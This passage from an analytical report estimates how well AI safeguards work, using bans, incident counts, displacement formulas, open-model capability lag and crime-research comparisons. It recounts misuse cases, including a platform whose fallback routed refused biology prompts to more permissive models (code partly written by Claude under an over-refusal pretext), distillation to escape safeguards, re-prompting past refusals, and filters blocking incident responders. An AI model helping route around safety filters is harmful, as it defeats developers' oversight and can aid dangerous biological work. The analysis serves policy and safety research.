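OpenAI replied that most of the testing might have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. IPM's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that parent and teenage accounts have to be linked for three hours before alerts work. Common Sense Media said this applied to only some of its accounts, and stood by its findings. The delay wouldn't explain why the chatbot also failed to provide more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that reviewers considered necessary.

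A comparison with a similar service that didn't change can remove trends that affect both:

*effect = (change in the service with the safeguard) − (change in the other service)*

Suppose reports of self-harm fall from 50 to 40 per 100,000 users on a service with the safeguard, and from 48 to 44 on one without it. The safeguard's estimated effect is a reduction of 6 per 100,000, which is the first service's fall of 10 minus the second's fall of 4. Comparing only the first service before and after would give 10. The estimate of 6 assumes that both services would have followed the same trend without the safeguard. It will also be wrong if at-risk users move from the first service to the second, because the first will then look safer and the second more dangerous.

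Adam's Law, a new Californian law, could provide such a comparison. From July 2027, it will require crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks. If companies introduce these measures only in California, researchers could compare teenagers there with those in other states. Researchers will learn much less if the companies change their products everywhere.

### What a rise in bans or incidents means

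Companies also publish counts of banned accounts, which are easy to misread. Ignoring mistaken bans, the number of bans is the product of three things:

*bans = users who misuse the model × share detected × share of detected users banned*

The table shows how different changes could double the number. The figures are invented.

| Situation | Users who misuse the model | Detected | Banned if detected | Bans |
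|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 20% | 50% | 1,000 |
| More misuse | 20,000 | 20% | 50% | 2,000 |
| Better detection | 10,000 | 40% | 50% | 2,000 |
| Stricter rules | 10,000 | 20% | 100% | 2,000 |
| Less misuse, much better detection | 5,000 | 80% | 50% | 2,000 |

In the last row, bans doubled while misuse fell by half. So the almost eightfold increase in Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026 is not by itself evidence that its models became more dangerous or better protected. To separate the causes of such an increase, a developer could apply last year's detectors and rules to a sample of this year's accounts. It could also have people review a random sample of accounts each year, including accounts that no system flagged.

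Such a sample has to be large if the misuse is rare. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), a pilot of a mental health chatbot, classifiers flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions as possible crises, and clinicians confirmed that the system had handled all 76 correctly. The researchers checked another 1,200 sessions and found no missed crises. But that result is consistent with a miss rate of up to 0.25%. At that rate, the classifiers would have missed about 18 crises in the whole pilot and caught only about 80% of all crises.

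Incident counts have similar problems. They can rise because a law starts to require reports, or because a well-known case leads others to come forward. Lawsuits may come years after the events. Bengio and colleagues note that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but that there is limited systematic data on how common and severe it is.

It is also hard to tell which incidents a model caused. Digital Trends reports that The Wall Street Journal counted at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, but cautions that this doesn't establish the cause. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 users would die by suicide in a year without any chatbot. Among 900 million users, that is 90,000 deaths. If the chatbot raised that number by 1%, it would cause 900 more deaths, which ordinary year-to-year changes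 could easily hide. The known cases could be a small part of the harm, or the chatbot might have made no difference in some of them.

### Estimating harm that has not happened

Counting incidents is even less useful for rare catastrophes, such as an attack with an engineered virus. If the chance of one is 1% a year, the probability of ten years without any is 90%. If a safeguard cuts the chance to 0.1% a year, that probability rises to 99%. Ten quiet years are likely in both cases, so they are weak evidence that the safeguard worked. Governments also leave people exposed if they wait for better data, but if they act early they risk making an ineffective measure permanent. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

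Researchers therefore have to estimate the risk from the steps that lead to a catastrophe, as Clymer and colleagues' safety case does. A simple estimate multiplies the number of attempted attacks, the share that get past the safeguards, the share of those that produce a working weapon, and the damage from each weapon. Near misses provide some evidence about these steps because they show which defences failed in practice.

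Errors multiply in such an estimate. If each of the four numbers could be three times too high or too low, their product could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction. The relative effect of a safeguard is easier to estimate. Suppose a new filter cuts the share of attackers who get past the safeguards from 20% to 5%. The estimated risk then falls by 75%, however many attackers there are, if the other steps stay the same.

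The attackers who get past a safety measure are probably the most skilled, so the risk may fall by less than the share of attackers stopped. If a measure stops 75% of attackers, but the rest are twice as likely as the average attacker to build a working weapon, the risk falls by only 50%.

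## Does harm that is blocked in one place move to another?

A filter that stops an attacker on one model prevents no harm if the attacker gets the same help elsewhere. The share of a safeguard's effect that remains depends on how many blocked attackers look for another way and how well it works for them.

The simplest way around a ban is to use another account. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train its own models on them. When Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set of accounts.

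People blocked by a filter may switch to a weaker model from the same company, use another provider, or run an open-weight model on their own machines.

Others keep using the same model but change how they ask. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less reliable once the developer split the work into small tasks. People can also go back to methods that don't involve AI, such as searching the web or paying an expert.

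### How much harm a safeguard averts

A simple formula includes the people who switch:

*harm averted = N × p × b × (1 − s × q)*

Here *N* is the number of attempts to cause harm, *p* is the share that would succeed without the safeguard, and *b* is the share that the safeguard blocks. Of the people it blocks, a share *s* switch to something else. Their chance of success there, divided by their chance on the original model without the safeguard, is *q*. If *q* is 0.5, they are half as likely to succeed.

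Suppose there are 1,000 harmful attempts, and 100 would succeed without the safeguard. The safeguard blocks 90 of those 100. Half of the people blocked try elsewhere, and they are 40% as likely to succeed there, which leads to 18 successes. The safeguard therefore prevents 72 successes overall, although a company that looks only at its own model would count 90.

The table keeps the first three numbers and changes the other two. All of them are invented.

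| What blocked people do | *s* | *q* | Successes elsewhere | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give up | 0 | – | 0 | 90 |
| Half switch to something less useful | 0.5 | 0.4 | 18 | 72 |
| All switch to something less useful | 1 | 0.4 | 36 | 54 |
| Half switch to something equally useful | 0.5 | 1 | 45 | 45 |
| All switch to something equally useful | 1 | 1 | 90 | 0 |
| All switch to something more useful | 1 | 1.2 | 108 | −18 |

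The safeguard doesn't change total harm when *s* × *q* equals 1, and it increases harm when the product is higher. Since *s*, the share of blocked people who switch, can't be more than 1, an increase requires *q* to be above 1, meaning that those who switch are more successful elsewhere than they would have been on the original model. This could happen if the first developer would have noticed and banned them halfway through, while the second service doesn't monitor its users. If only half of the blocked people switch, they would have to be more than twice as successful elsewhere for the safeguard to increase total harm.

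Switching to another model defeats a safeguard only if nearly everyone switches and the other model is about as good for their purpose, so the common objection that people will "just use another model" is incomplete. Comparable models are easy to find for some tasks, such as writing a convincing scam message, but much harder to find for advanced biological research.

The formula uses averages, but people who switch, like those who get past a safeguard, are probably more skilled than the rest. Suppose the half who switch would have achieved 80 of the 90 successes that the safeguard prevents. With *q* still at 0.4, they achieve 32 elsewhere, so the safeguard averts a net 58 successes instead of 72.

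### The researcher who used the weakest models

A case in Anthropic's report suggests that blocked harm can move to something less useful. In May 2026, the company discovered that a researcher in a country where it doesn't offer Claude was using the model to plan experiments on highly pathogenic bird flu. The researcher wanted to know how the virus adapts to mammals and causes severe disease beyond the lungs and airways. Such work could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create a dangerous strain.

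The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The biology filters on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used only two of the company's weakest models, starting with Claude Sonnet 4 and moving to Claude Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.

Anthropic estimates that these models provided limited uplift, much less than a stronger model would have. In the formula's terms, this researcher switched, but *q* was well below 1. The estimate is plausible because Anthropic had found that neither model could do biology research at an expert level.

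But Anthropic made the estimate itself, and it has an interest in showing that its filters work. Anthropic describes the help as mainly "clerical", yet the models also helped design the study and decide which experiments to do first. Outsiders can't judge how much that help mattered without seeing the conversations. The researcher may also have used other companies' models for the harder questions, and Anthropic would not necessarily know.

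This protection also weakens as the cheapest models improve, unless the company extends its filters to them.

### Automatic switching to a competitor

The platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude is a clearer case of displacement. Its developer knew that Anthropic's biology filters were blocking some of its customers. To improve the service for them, the developer built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

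After Anthropic's bans in May, the developer went further and routed biology prompts to more permissive models. A test of the software sent it prompts that Claude normally rejects and failed if any reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer had presented it as a way to reduce over-refusal.

Scientists on this platform did not need to find another model or even know that Claude would have refused, so for them *s* was probably close to 1. Anthropic doesn't say how good the competitor's answers were, so we can't estimate *q* from this case. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude later helped edit its results.

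### Resellers and multiple suppliers

In another case in the report, a reseller passed requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers to Claude through a single account. The customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with the model within days. One used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the doses and the statistics. The applicant proposed to identify genes that help orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, escape the immune system.

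This work focused on weakening the virus, so Anthropic's filters didn't block it and the customer had no reason to switch models. The case is more informative about account bans. The reseller's operator logged in through some of the same proxies as a network of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. If a reseller can keep opening accounts, a ban may interrupt its customers only briefly. A ban also cuts off everyone who shares the account, whatever they were using it for.

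The studio behind the deceptive dating apps used several companies' models from the start. Claude played the artificial personas and wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The studio hired real people to handle video calls and other tasks that Claude couldn't do, and a smaller model from another company suggested replies for them. That model also scored faces for attractiveness and helped check photos and voices. An image-editing model produced pictures for the profiles.

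The studio chose these models for different jobs, so this isn't evidence that it moved after a block. But a business that already has several suppliers could probably replace one quickly, especially for casual conversation, which doesn't require the most capable model. Companies can make such a move harder by sharing information. Anthropic gave the other AI companies details of the operation so that each could look for the studio among its own customers.

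Anthropic can notice when a blocked person returns with a new account or moves to a weaker Claude model. It usually can't see what people do after they leave for a competitor, and people who give up don't appear in reports. The cases prove that displacement happens, but they aren't enough to estimate what share of blocked people switch.

Sometimes a ban comes too late to stop the harm. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account stopped further design work with Claude but not the surveillance.

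### When a filter blocks the defenders

Legitimate work can move for the same reasons as misuse. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, investigators there wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which had to include real attack commands and malicious code.

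The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. It helped them reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The investigators' company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model themselves also meant they didn't have to send stolen credentials or attack data to anyone else.

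Hugging Face therefore lost some time but could still do the work. A small company under attack might not have the hardware to run such a model or staff who know how. As Commey argues about withholding models, a restriction mainly affects people who can't get a substitute.

The harm-averted formula leaves out this loss, but a second one can estimate it:

*protection lost = D × v × f × (1 − s × q)*

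*D* is the number of defenders, *v* is the number of harmful successes each would prevent, and *f* is the share of their work that the filter wrongly blocks. The other two letters mean the same as before, but their values here are specific to defenders.

Suppose 200 defenders would each prevent an average of 0.5 successful attacks, and the filter blocks 20% of their work. If none had another model, 20 more attacks would succeed. If all switched to a model that is 90% as useful, the increase would be only 2, and the filter's overall benefit in the earlier example would fall from 72 to 70. If only a quarter could switch, the increase would be 15.5 and the benefit would be 56.5.

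The case quickly became part of the argument over open models. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, saw no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that a company under attack can't have its tools refuse to examine malicious code. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who campaigns for open models, called the incident a clear example of how open models make cyber defence easier.

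Sacks's argument is strongest for reading attack logs, which GLM-5.2 evidently did well enough. It is less convincing for hacking as a whole, because CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. An attacker who had to switch to it would lose some ability, even if an investigator would lose very little.

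Others doubt how much open models help defenders. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of SaferAI calls the benefit overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Trusted access could also help, but a company would have to apply in advance, because even a review of a few days is too slow once an attack has begun.

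### How long before an open model catches up

Open models keep improving, so *q* rises over time for anyone willing to use one. The lag between closed and open models roughly indicates how long a safeguard can keep a particular ability from these people.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into an index of general ability. On this index, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026.

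*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills. The institute gave models 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or taking software apart to see how it works. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

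Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure. As of October, the best open model on Epoch's index of cyber ability, GLM-5.3, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

| What the tests measured | Period or open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
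| Separate cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber ability (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't show clearly whether open models are catching up. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, and its latest figure is smaller. But Epoch's estimate of the lag in general ability rose slightly between October 2025, when it was about three months, and 2026. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large improvements in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

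The true lag may be longer than standard tests suggest. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would turn four months into nearly eight. The article also notes that tests may overstate the gap, because researchers often test open models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run the models less well than their developers do.

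Suppose people make 1,000 harmful attempts a month, and *q* rises steadily from 0.4 to 1 over the six months after a closed model's release. With the other numbers from the first example, a safeguard would have these effects:

| Time since release | *q* | Averted per month if half switch | Averted per month if all switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 0.4 | 72 | 54 |
| Three months | 0.7 | 58.5 | 27 |
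| Six months | 1 | 45 | 0 |

Over the six months, the safeguard would prevent about 351 harmful successes if half of the blocked people switch and 162 if all of them do. The lag before an open model catches up therefore matters most for determined attackers. The safeguard is still useful after that against people who give up when a model refuses.

Companies that host large open models may also filter requests, so a safeguard may last longer in practice. The refusals built into open models add little delay. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

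Fixes that defenders make in the meantime help only once users have installed them. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 per release.

The lag depends partly on how well closed models resist distillation, in which another company trains its own model on the closed model's answers. In Anthropic's research, distillation could pass on dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the collected answers contained little about those subjects. The safeguards don't carry over, so the ability moves to a model with fewer protections, and attackers can switch to that model later.

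According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to collect Claude Fable's answers to hacking problems before it released GLM-5.3. Fable's cybersecurity safeguards made the answers less useful, and Z.ai eventually gave up. Its employees switched to another American company's leading model and to the older Claude Opus 4.6, which they used mainly to grade the other model's answers. Anthropic says they chose these models because they considered the safeguards weaker. Anthropic is describing a competitor, so its account needs independent confirmation. If it is accurate, strong safeguards on one model did not stop Z.ai from getting similar material elsewhere.

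### Teenagers and companion chatbots

Displacement is different when a measure restricts the same person it protects. In November 2025, Character.AI, a service where people talk with AI characters, stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations. A teenager who had spent hours a day there might spend more time with friends or watch more videos. They might also open an account with a false age, move to another companion app, or start using a general chatbot such as ChatGPT as a companion.

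The formula still applies if a "success" means a conversation that harms the user. But *q* can more easily exceed 1, because a smaller application may have no crisis referrals or parental controls. Suppose a restriction prevents 90 harmful conversations on one service. If 60% of the affected teenagers move to a service where they are twice as likely to have one, 108 harmful conversations happen there, 18 more than the restriction prevented.

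When a company restricts teenage users, the number of teenage accounts will fall whether those users have stopped, left for another service or claimed to be adults, so the company's own usage figures can't show whether harm has moved elsewhere. Researchers could survey the same teenagers before and after a restriction, or record which applications they use, with their and their parents' consent. They would also need to measure loneliness and distress, since some teenagers may lose a source of comfort without replacing it.

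Adults can react in similar ways when a developer removes a model they are attached to. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o because users complained, but counting complaints would miss people who quietly moved to a competitor.

### What crime research suggests

Criminologists have long asked whether making crime harder in one place just displaces it to another. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder or riskier to commit, such as better locks or street lighting. The evaluations contained 574 observations of what happened to crime that the measures did not target directly. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations. In 27%, crime also fell where the measure did not apply. When displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

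The 26% is the share of observations in which displacement was found, not the share of crime that moved, so it can't replace *s* in the formula. One evaluation could contribute several observations. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or a spillover benefit, and recommends using the numbers only as a general guide.

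A later review of policing concentrated in small areas, *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), concluded that displacement was "far from inevitable" and that benefits for nearby areas seemed more likely.

Spillover benefits are plausible for AI too. A person who loses an account may assume that other companies are also watching. Shared information about a criminal group can help other companies ban it before it moves to them. The formula leaves out such benefits, so it can underestimate what a safeguard achieves.

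However, switching models is usually much easier than moving a burglary to a new area. A burglar has to travel, learn the area and risk standing out. A chatbot user can paste the same request into another chatbot within a minute, and the virologists' platform made even that step unnecessary. The share of people who switch could therefore be much higher than the share found in most crime research. But the next chatbot may be worse at the task, whereas a burglar may find houses on the next street that are just as easy to enter.

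The comparison with crime is probably most useful for casual misuse. Someone who asks for malware out of curiosity or anger may lose interest after a refusal, much as a locked door deters a thief who was only passing by. The comparison is less useful for the organised groups in Anthropic's report, which had money, technical staff and a reason to keep trying.

Crime researchers also have better data. They can count crimes in the protected area, in the streets around it and in a similar area further away, often from the records of one police force. AI companies keep separate records and define misuse differently. If they agreed on a definition, they could estimate displacement between them:

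*share displaced = extra misuse at other companies / misuse prevented at the first company*

Each company would compare its count with the number it expected from earlier trends. If requests for malware fell 1,000 below the expected number at the company with a new filter and rose a combined 300 above it at two competitors, the share displaced would be 30%. Companies that host open models could add their counts, but nobody would see the requests of people who run a model at home. The estimate would be least reliable for determined attackers, because they are the most likely to run their own model.
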